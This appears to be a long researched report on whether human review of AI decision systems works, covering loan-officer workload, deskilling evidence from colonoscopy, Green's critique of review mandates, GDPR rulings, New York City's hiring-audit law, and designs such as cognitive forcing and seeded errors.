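The Home Office says that the tool only makes recommendations and that a member of staff considers each one. It also says, in a document from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, that it sets no targets for how many recommendations staff accept or reject. A statement on behalf of people affected by the tool, published by Privacy International, says that officials sometimes accept recommendations without giving reasons, as the training materials allow.

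These accounts don't report how many recommendations officials accept or how many are wrong. The design gives officials a reason to agree with the tool, but its effect is unknown.

Such a rule could matter a great deal to a reviewer who is short of time, because each error he or she finds leaves less time for the other cases. If explaining a rejection took five minutes in the example of 500 cases a day, writing up all 25 errors would take just over two hours, more than a quarter of the day. That would leave about 45 seconds for each of the other 475 cases.

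An organisation can still have good reasons to ask staff why they rejected a recommendation, because the explanations create a record of the system's faults and may discourage careless overrides. But if only rejections need an explanation, the organisation doesn't learn whether anybody looked at the cases that staff accepted. Making rejection more work than acceptance also doesn't stop all disagreement. In Allegheny County, call workers needed a supervisor's approval to decline a case marked for mandatory investigation, and they still declined almost three in ten.

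### Responsibility without power

A loan officer with enough time and information may correct four wrong scores in a morning, but the same fault will produce more unless somebody can repair or stop the system. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish people who correct individual outputs from people who watch results over days or weeks and can have the system retrained or redesigned. They add a separate role for enforcing laws and contracts. If the officer's corrections never reach the people with authority over the system, reviewers can correct single decisions while the system gets worse.

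A loan officer who wants to avoid blame also has good reason to accept every refusal the score recommends. If the officer overrides a refusal and the customer defaults, the officer's name is on the override, but the bank will probably never find out if the officer confirms a wrong refusal.

Accepting the AI's output doesn't always protect the officer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for situations in which people take the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. A bank's policy that "a human makes the final decision" can have this effect. If the system approves a disastrous loan, the record names an officer who had 58 seconds to look at it.

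A bank can pay reviewers to stay vigilant, but the pay needed rises with the AI's accuracy, according to an analysis by Bastani and Cachon reported in *Flow-by-Flow*. To illustrate, suppose a proper check takes effort the reviewer values at €3 and catches 80% of errors, and the bank pays a bonus for each error found. If 5% of outputs are wrong, the reviewer finds an error in 4% of checks, so the bonus must be at least €75 to make checking worthwhile. If 1% are wrong, it must be at least €375. *Flow-by-Flow* adds that even motivated reviewers can check only a limited number of cases.

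Targets that reward speed discourage careful review. An officer with a target of 500 cases gains nothing by spending six minutes on one of them. Cigna's bulk denials are an extreme example. The Home Office says it has no targets for accepting IPIC's recommendations, but a backlog or a target for completed cases could still push staff towards the quicker answer.

### Skills that fade

Reviewing an AI system's work may gradually leave people unable to judge it. Bainbridge observed that skills deteriorate when people don't use them, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring an automated process may in effect be inexperienced again. Yet the operator usually has to take over because something has gone wrong, which calls for more skill than normal. She also warned that the automated plants of her time relied on former manual operators, whose successors would never have learned to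 do the work by hand.

The same could happen in offices. The KPMG partner notes in Business Today that credit analysts learned by doing junior work and being corrected, and that companies often automate this work first. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* asks when a lawyer who has spent two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts but writing none will lose the ability to notice a strategic omission. Both are opinion pieces, and neither measures how quickly such skills fade.

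The best-known measurements come from colonoscopy, where doctors examine the bowel with a camera and AI software can mark suspicious growths. Sánchez describes a 2025 Polish study that compared how doctors performed without the software before and after it became part of their routine. The share of these unassisted examinations in which they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Because the study only compared two periods, a change in patients or working conditions could explain part of the drop, and Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs confirmation.

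A later study found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
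|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse without the software than it had at the start.

This is good evidence against a large and inevitable loss of skill, but it doesn't rule out a smaller one. For the experienced doctors, the rate was 28.3% before the AI, and the confidence interval for the rate afterwards extends down to about 23%. The software also hadn't improved their results, so they may never have come to depend on it. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss. And the study didn't count growths smaller than 5 millimetres, although in a trial that Sánchez describes, much of the software's benefit came from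 finding small ones.

AI could help people learn a skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI later did better than those trained conventionally. But the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so the two groups may have differed in talent or teachers.

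All these studies measured how well people do the task without AI, which isn't quite the same as how well they catch its mistakes. A doctor who has become slower at finding growths might still notice when the AI marks one that isn't there. The evidence supports a bank testing its officers' unaided judgment from time to time, but it doesn't show that their judgment must decline.

### What training can fix

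Training can help reviewers who don't know that the system makes mistakes or what those mistakes look like. In an experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of people who received a warning said they had noticed errors in the AI's advice, compared with 81.6% of those who received none. But these are self-reports, and people may still follow wrong advice, as the doctors trained in AI literacy did.

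Other failures need structural changes to the workflow, the staffing or the reviewers' authority. For the reviewer with 500 cases a day, training that made every six-minute check perfect would raise the detection rate only from 13% to 16%, because 420 cases would still go unread. Adding a second reviewer of the same quality would double the rate from 13% to 26%. A screen that showed the payslip next to the score would have the same effect if it cut each check to three minutes without making the checks less accurate.

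Training can't show officers a document that is missing from their screen, or let them stop a system that only the provider can switch off. Officers can learn to write better reasons for rejecting a score, but accepting it will still be quicker until the bank changes the form or the target.

Attention to rare errors also seems hard to improve by instruction. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the effect "particularly stubborn". According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce it, including making people slow down and having two people search together. Only one increased detection, which was adding bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, between the rare ones. It also increased false alarms.

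Keeping up a skill takes both training and changes to how the work is organised. Bainbridge argued that people won't understand or remember much of what they learn in a classroom unless they also practise it. She suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them a simulator. For a loan officer, this would mean deciding some applications without the score, and the bank would have to set aside the time. Bainbridge thought the most successful automated systems might need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

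A company can tell which kind of problem it has by giving reviewers the same wrong outputs twice, first in their ordinary work and later with plenty of time and the full file. Reviewers who miss the errors both times may need training, but those who miss them only in ordinary work already know enough to find them. The mammogram study was close to such a test. Of the 15 cancers that radiologists missed in ordinary work, seven were found by all six radiologists in the later session, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. More training in recognising cancer would probably have done little to prevent the misses that all six caught later.

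## Have laws that require review or audits reduced harm?

There is no good evidence yet that laws requiring human review or audits have reduced harm from AI systems. This doesn't show that the laws have failed, because some of them don't apply yet, and New York City's law on hiring software, which researchers have studied closely, doesn't produce the data they would need to measure its effect.

### Green's case against required review

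Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that governments have made human review a central safeguard without checking whether people can do it. He collected 41 documents from around the world: 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of policy guidance, and ten documents about controversial risk scores in US criminal justice and child welfare. His subject is government, but he thinks much of the analysis applies elsewhere too. The documents ask for three forms of oversight:

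| What the policy asks for | Documents | Green's main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on decisions made "solely" by a machine | 20 | Adding a token human is enough to escape the rule |
| Human discretion to depart from the algorithm | 14 | People often depart from it in the wrong cases |
| "Meaningful" human involvement | 7 | No policy defines it, and its usual ingredients don't reliably improve decisions |

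Limits on solely automated decisions, such as Article 22 of the GDPR, change nothing where a person already makes the final decision, as judges and child-welfare workers usually do. Many of these laws also let people request a human review after a decision. Green objects that people must then request the review themselves, after the decision has already harmed them, and may not know they have the right to do so.

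Reviewers' discretion can make decisions worse. Judges in several US jurisdictions see a score that estimates the risk of releasing a defendant before trial, and they frequently override recommendations to release people. They are also often harsher with Black defendants than with white defendants who have the same score. Other reviewers trust the system too much. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were.

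Policies that require meaningful review usually say the reviewer must be able to disagree with the system, understand it, and weigh all the relevant information. Green argues that judges can already disagree, and that explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more. A score also draws attention to whatever it measures. In simulated bail and sentencing decisions, risk scores made people give more weight to risk relative to other considerations.

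Green also claims that required review makes faulty systems look safe. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score can't improve sentences unless it changes some of them. He argues that if the court didn't trust the score, it should have barred judges from considering it instead of relying on them to correct its errors.

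Finally, required review can shift blame onto the people with the least power over the system. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a "horrible investigation" and said the technology hadn't failed. Yet he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to use and supply such a system.

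### Institutional oversight

Green proposes "institutional oversight", under which an agency must justify a system, and show evidence for any human review, before using it in high-stakes decisions. He does not want governments to abolish review and let algorithms decide alone.

The agency would first ask whether the use is acceptable at all. Green thinks some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, are unjust however accurate the technology becomes. For other uses, the answer depends on how much individual judgment the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. An algorithm counts as trustworthy only if it has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness and outsiders can examine how it works.

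| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, mostly or alone | People decide, with the algorithm only where research shows a benefit |

Under this scheme, a bank might use a well-tested system to automate decisions about small overdrafts but leave it out of decisions about customers in financial distress, unless experiments showed that it helped the officers who make them.

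If people will work with the algorithm, the agency has to test them together. Green suggests starting with quick, cheap laboratory tests on members of the public, then testing the professionals who would do the job. The agency could adopt the system only if these tests suggested that it would improve people's decisions and that people could oversee it as intended. The agency would also have to monitor the system after adopting it, for example by checking whether staff override it more often for one racial group than for another.

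The agency would then publish its report, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the system. Green bases this proposal on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. A company has no voters, so a regulator would probably have to approve a bank's system.

### Replies to Green

Much of Green's evidence concerns badly designed review, so it can't show that good review is impossible. He acknowledges that Allegheny County's call workers corrected many errors, and he says that whether better design would help is an open empirical question. Later evidence is also more mixed than his conclusion. The radiologists at Northwell Health, who examined the scans themselves, corrected far more errors in the software's results than they introduced.

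Green doubts that design can solve the whole problem. Like Bainbridge, he points out that agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff, then ask the same staff to judge the predictions. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues partly supports him. It found that when people were worse than the AI at a task, adding them usually made the results less accurate than the AI alone.

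Green doesn't propose abolishing review, and there are good reasons to keep it. Without the call workers, Allegheny County would have acted on faulty scores until somebody noticed. A person can also listen to an appeal or stop a system that has broken down.

Green's test is harder to defend while an agency has no evidence that review works. Suppose its staff get 10% of decisions wrong, the algorithm alone gets 5% wrong, and staff reviewing the algorithm get 7% wrong. Review fails as a safeguard because it adds errors, but the agency still makes three fewer errors per 100 decisions than its staff did before. Green's test would keep the agency from using the system until it found a better form of review, unless the decision needed so little discretion that the algorithm could make it alone. Waiting might be worthwhile if an agency rarely repairs a system once it is running, or if the remaining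 errors fall mainly on one group. Otherwise, waiting could do more harm than using the system with flawed review.

Green also gives no results from agencies that have tried his proposal, although he demands that kind of evidence from others. A written justification can become a formality, just as a signature can. He describes robust public participation as an open challenge.

### Real and token review under the GDPR

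European regulators and courts have tried to stop companies from avoiding Article 22 by using a token reviewer. Green quotes 2018 guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, which said that oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The UK regulator wrote in 2020 that a decision doesn't escape the rule just because a human has "rubberstamped" it. The UK has since replaced Article 22 with articles that contain a similar test, under which a decision counts as solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement.

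In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated over suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the drivers' cases. A lower court had accepted this in 2021, but the appeal court found that the human role was little more than symbolic. In a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company, the lower court had found that a system deducted money from drivers' earnings without human intervention.

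The SCHUFA judgment was broader. Under it, a credit score can count as the automated decision even when a bank formally decides on the loan.

These rulings give companies a reason to keep evidence of what their reviewers do. But a court's finding that a review is genuine doesn't show how many errors the review catches. Rulings also come late. The Uber drivers waited at least two years for theirs after losing their accounts.

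Regulators could make decisions worse if they judged human review by how often people disagree with the system. According to Green, both the 2018 and the 2020 guidance warn that decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. Yet if an AI system is wrong in 1% of cases, a perfect reviewer will agree with it 99% of the time. A company worried about its agreement rate could tell staff to override the system more often, and they might then change correct decisions. Planting errors in the system's output and counting how many reviewers catch would be a better test.

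### Laws without results yet

California goes further than asking for meaningful human involvement in decisions about whether a treatment is medically necessary. Since January 2025, it has required a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to make these decisions, and has barred AI tools from refusing treatment as medically unnecessary. The professional must consider the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

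This last requirement may matter most. Doctors signed Cigna's bulk denials too, so a law that requires only a doctor's decision could leave such a process almost unchanged. There seem to be no published results on whether physician-review laws reduce wrongful denials. Counting appeals would miss any wrongful denials that patients accept, so researchers would need independent doctors to recheck random samples of denials from before and after such a law.

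The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, don't apply yet, so no one can measure whether they reduce harm. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

As with workplace safety certificates, companies may improve while they prepare, so researchers who want to measure the Act's effect should start counting errors well before those dates.

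### New York City's bias audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required a yearly independent bias audit of certain automated tools that employers use to hire or promote people in the city. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that they use the tool. The law does not require a person to review each decision.

The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and racial or ethnic groups. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's "impact ratio" is their selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often, 40% ÷ 50%, or 0.8. Under a common US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3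 and comply with it, though other discrimination laws would still apply.

The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human conclusion. An employer whose recruiters give the output less weight may not need an audit, even if a competitor with the same software does. Having a human in the loop can therefore exempt a company from the audit requirement, much as a bank falls outside Article 22 when a human makes a genuine decision.

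#### Few published audits

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) asked 155 students to look for audit reports and candidate notices from 391 employers, as a job seeker would. The students searched in October and November 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. After the researchers checked the findings and contacted employers, they had 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 11 employers had published both.

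The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law by not publishing an audit. Some may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has broken the law. The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell University graduates, so it may not represent other parts of the job market.

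The audits that employers published may give too favorable a picture. Only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but employers had a reason to hide bad results, since a low ratio could help someone sue for discrimination. In a companion study, several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also know of an employer that removed its report, which had shown ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

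#### What the audits leave out

Results were less favourable in a larger collection. Gerchick and colleagues found 116 audits published by early November 2024, and 53% of them contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is a share of audits, while the nine out of 386 is a share of individual ratios, so the two aren't directly comparable.

A good ratio can mislead if the auditor doesn't know the sex or race of many applicants, and 83% of the audits lacked this information for some people. Suppose the tool in the earlier example had also assessed 20 women whose sex the auditor didn't know. If the tool rejected them all, it would have selected 40 of 120 women, and the true ratio would be 0.67 instead of 0.8. If it selected them all, the true ratio would be 1.

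Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to the published audits and found that 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. That figure assumes that the missing applicants all belonged to one group, which is unlikely. If they resembled the known applicants, the share fell to 28%.

The law also lets auditors combine data from several employers that use the same tool, so a company can publish an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. If there isn't enough real data, auditors can use test data. Some auditors gave imaginary applicants randomly generated scores, which can't show how the tool treats real people.

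In the public audits of face-analysis products, outsiders controlled both the testing and the release of the results. Under Local Law 144, the employer decides whether the law applies, hires the auditor and posts the results.

#### How the city checked compliance

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported that the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 was ineffective. The responsible city department had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential cases.

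Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had published the results. They write for DCI, which carries out such audits and could gain from stricter enforcement.

The 17 are potential violations, so they don't establish that 17 companies broke the law. If all 17 were real and included the one the city had found, the department detected at most about 6% of them. The department had a formal workbook for such investigations and could have consulted the city's technology office, but according to DLA Piper it used neither when it judged possible violations.

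The 32 companies were also unusually cooperative. They came from lists, compiled at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, of employers that had published audits. Checking them could reveal poor audits, but not companies that had failed to publish a required audit.

For those companies, the city relied mainly on complaints. The Comptroller's staff tested the city's telephone hotline, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The department said it had no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but a lack of complaints is weak evidence of compliance if most complaints never reach the department. Rejected applicants may also not know that software assessed them.

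The department fully accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller found. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), the department has since received more money and staff under a new commissioner and has become more aggressive. The law may therefore have more effect in future than in its first two years.

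The city also relies on its own agencies to report the AI tools they use. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) describes a later state audit of this reporting. In reply, the city's technology office pointed to the record number of tools in its latest annual report. A longer list makes it easier to find systems that need checking, but it doesn't show that those systems do less harm.

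#### Did discrimination fall?

Nobody seems to have measured discrimination in New York hiring before and after Local Law 144. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't know whether the law has reduced discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor.

Comparing the published ratios over time wouldn't show whether the law reduced harm. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 version for only 13 of the 25 audit reports from 2023, and some of the new versions seemed to use data from the same period as the old ones. If employers with low ratios stop publishing, the average will rise even if no tool has changed. For example, ratios of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1 average 0.8, but if the employers with the two lowest withhold their audits, the average becomes 0.9.

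The law may have had effects that don't appear in any audit. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. Any bias in the software no longer affects those New York decisions, but applicants benefit only if the recruiters who now decide discriminate less than the software did, and the law doesn't require audits of the recruiters.

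A better study would send employers pairs of fictitious applications that differ only in, say, the applicant's sex or apparent race. Researchers could compare the responses in New York with those in similar cities, before and after the law. This would measure the whole hiring process, including human decisions, and employers couldn't withhold the results. It would need suitable data from before July 2023, which researchers can no longer collect.

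Illinois law is more direct. Since 1 January 2026, employers there may not use AI in employment decisions if it has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Publishing a bad result isn't enough to comply. But an employer that never measures how its software treats different groups could break the rule without knowing, and a regulator that waits for complaints might not find out either.

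## Which designs make human review work better?

A company can change which cases people review, what they see, how much time they have and who checks their work. The best evidence for any of these changes comes from a large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. Some other designs have been tested only in experiments, and several are based on arguments that nobody seems to have tested.

### Four conditions for effective review

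Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a reviewer is effective only if they have causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. A bank can define an observable measure for each condition.

Causal power means that the reviewer can prevent the harm. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. A loan officer's "reject" button could be one if a later step restores the score-based decision. The bank could check this by tracing 50 overrides to the letters that customers received, and by holding a drill in which an officer tries to stop the system.

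A lack of power may also make people feel they understand a situation less well. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one. They also saw a weaker link between their actions and the crash. These perceptions don't show that participants without a choice overlooked more.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and respond to it. The bank can test for this by showing an experienced officer some wrong scores on the usual screen, with no time limit. If this officer can't find the errors, the screen lacks information that a busy colleague would need.

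Self-control is the ability to choose an action and carry it out, and it requires attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind would wander. The bank could compare how many planted errors its officers catch in the first and last hours of a shift.

A reviewer has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risk. A manager who must both prevent unfair hiring and invite only the best candidates may face a conflict if the fair choice is someone who looks weaker on paper. At the bank, the officers' targets and bonuses would be evidence of whether they face a similar conflict.

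According to Sterz and colleagues, people with the first three of these qualities are morally responsible for reducing the risk. An officer who lacks one of them therefore isn't responsible for a missed error, even if the bank's records name that officer as the decision-maker.

The conditions come from a conceptual analysis, so they don't show how many errors a qualified reviewer will catch. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is sufficient, because that depends on the setting. A bank therefore still has to measure its officers' detection and false override rates. The following designs could improve those rates or help to measure them:

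| Design | Main cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sending cases to people by risk | Errors among cases that get less review | Tested in real work |
| Describing a case instead of recommending a decision | Possibly less benefit from good advice | Tested only in experiments |
| Cognitive forcing | More rejection of correct outputs | Tested only in experiments |
| Seeded errors, to measure reviewers | Time spent on planted cases | Tested in real work |
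| Seeded errors, to keep reviewers alert | More false alarms | Tested only in experiments |
| Equal effort to accept and reject | Time spent writing reasons | Argued for without a test |
| Limits on cases per reviewer | More staff or longer waits | Argued for without a test |
| Monitoring overall patterns | Analysts' time and false alarms | Argued for without a test |
| Independent checks on reviewers | A second group of experts | Argued for without a test |

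### Sending cases to people by risk

A bank could send its officers only the applications on which the AI is most likely to be wrong. Suppose the AI gets 500 of 10,000 decisions wrong, and 350 of those errors are among the 2,000 applications it is least certain about. Officers who catch 60% of errors and wrongly change 2% of correct decisions would correct 210 errors in this group and introduce 33 new ones. That leaves 323 wrong decisions in total, compared with 390 if the same officers reviewed all 10,000.

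Reviewing fewer cases works better here because the officers no longer overturn correct decisions among the other 8,000, but the 150 errors in that group now reach customers unreviewed. The calculation also depends on the officers' rates staying the same, and uncertain cases may be harder to judge.

One way to sort cases is conformal prediction, which Sterz and colleagues describe. The system proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the decision is automatic. Otherwise, a person chooses. On some tasks, decisions were more accurate when people had to choose from the proposed set. A loan decision has only two possible answers, so an uncertain set would contain both. The bank would benefit from the sorting, but the set wouldn't help the loan officer choose.

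The bank should choose which cases reviewers check, rather than leaving the choice to them. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, reviewers preferred some alternatives to checking every AI-graded test. These included looking at borderline cases, which is sensible, but also concentrating on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade.

#### The Swedish screening trial

MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden, tested a cautious form of sorting in which an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and also helped them detect cancers. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* lists 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the control group.

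The final results appeared in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The main outcome was interval cancers, which screening had not found and which were diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so AI didn't increase the share of healthy women who had a false alarm.

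AI also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, while the number of cancers found rose by 29%, according to earlier results from the trial cited in ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* says that AI reduces cancer diagnoses in the following years by 12%. That is too strong. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower in the AI group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could be chance. The researchers had set out to show that the rate with AI was at most 20% higher, and the trial narrowly met that standard. The evidence that screening with AI found a larger share of cancers is stronger, because that difference was statistically significant.

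The trial shows that a well-designed combination of AI and radiologists can replace standard double reading. It doesn't show how many AI errors the radiologists caught, because no group used AI alone. It also doesn't show how much of the effect came from sorting and how much came from the AI helping to detect cancers.

At least one radiologist still read every mammogram. A bank that lets its AI decide 8,000 applications alone would have much less human review, so it should recheck a random sample of those decisions. In the EU, the decisions could also fall under Article 22 of the GDPR.

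### Describing a case instead of recommending a decision

An AI system could tell a loan officer "high predicted risk of default" instead of "decline". *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* tested a similar change with 438 clinicians and 516 other people. They read about mental health emergencies and decided whether to call for medical help or the police.

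Without AI, both groups' decisions showed no bias. When a biased system recommended what to do, they chose to call the police more often in emergencies involving African-American or Muslim men. When the same kind of system only flagged a feature of the case, their decisions stayed unbiased.

This is encouraging because screens are easy to reword, and both clinicians and members of the public benefited. But the flags worked by leaving people's judgment intact, which helps only if that judgment is good. If the AI is more accurate than the bank's officers, a flag that hardly influences them might prevent fewer of their mistakes. The experiment took place online, so officers might respond differently after seeing the same flag thousands of times.

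### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing makes people think about a case before they can accept the AI's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared three versions. In one, people had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion. In another, they made their own decision first and could then change it. In the third, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion to appear.

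The researchers analysed the answers of 199 people recruited online. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. The simulated AI identified this ingredient correctly in 75% of cases. The table shows how often participants chose the right ingredient to remove:

| Questions | No AI | AI with an explanation | AI with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
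| Those the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing, which means designing a system so that people have to think before they accept the AI's answer, more than tripled the share of correct choices when the AI was wrong. But people still did much worse on those questions than they would have done without AI. Across all questions, forcing made no significant difference to the share of correct choices, and the three versions of it worked about equally well.

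Despite the overall result, participants did worse with forcing on the questions the AI answered correctly. The AI was wrong a quarter of the time, so the figures imply that when it was correct, participants were right about 72% of the time with an explanation but only 67% with forcing. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, also read the study as showing that forcing reduces reliance on correct AI answers.

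Forcing raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about five when the AI was right. If both effects stayed the same, forcing would raise overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. With an AI that is wrong 5% of the time, it would lower overall accuracy by almost four points. The exact threshold won't apply to a bank, but any bank with an accurate system faces the same problem.

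#### Tests with professionals and written work

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) found a similar pattern in an experiment with 19 veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars, which was considering using the AI system. Each radiologist looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Some saw the AI's answers immediately, while the others had to record their own first.

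The radiologists who made their own judgment before seeing the AI's answers agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely changed their minds afterwards, and when they disagreed with the AI they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Those who saw the AI's answers immediately also accepted its mistakes, so they gained little accuracy even though the AI was more accurate than they were. The order made little difference for critical or life-threatening findings.

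Having officers judge first took no more time, and it would also show a bank how accurate they are without AI. This may be a better reason to adopt the practice than the hope that officers will correct themselves.

A design can also force people to think by asking them a question. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI system produced a plan and a draft. Some had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, and others had to consider what would happen if one of its steps changed. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance most and didn't increase mental effort. Asking both questions seemed to add no benefit and may have been harmful. Participants thought the question about changing a step was more helpful, so a company that chose a design by asking its staff might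 pick the weaker one.

Other results are less favourable. *Who Does What?*, a review of language models' roles in decisions, notes that forcing may worsen automation bias in some settings. In the heart-sound experiment, judging first didn't protect doctors from an AI system that was always wrong.

If forcing mainly makes people less willing to follow the AI, it would raise accuracy where the AI is often wrong and lower it where the AI is usually right. That would explain some of this conflict, but not every failure. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists were more willing to accept an AI recommendation that matched their own judgment. So if an officer and the AI make the same mistake, judging first may only make the officer more certain.

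Having officers judge a case before they see the AI's recommendation catches errors in some experiments, but that alone doesn't justify requiring it for every case. A bank has more to gain from it on uncertain applications, where the AI is often wrong, or where a missed error does far more harm than a false override. Even there, the bank should test on its own cases whether this works better than showing officers the recommendation first.

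### Seeded errors

Airports have long tested baggage screeners with threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. The screener then gets a message that they caught or missed a fictional item. This lets the airport measure detection rates during ordinary shifts, and it gives screeners regular feedback on spotting threats they almost never encounter for real.

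Evans and colleagues planted mammograms in radiologists' ordinary work, and a bank could do the same with loan applications.

It is less certain that planting errors makes people better at finding real ones. In laboratory work by Wolfe and colleagues, bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection but also false alarms. Real bombs are too rare for an airport to check whether screeners who find fictional bombs would also find real ones. Screeners might also learn to recognise pictures that look artificial.

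The feedback itself may help reviewers improve. Sterz and colleagues point to evidence that people who see a system's errors during training can get better at spotting them later. A bank could therefore show an officer each missed error within a few minutes, along with the document that would have revealed it.

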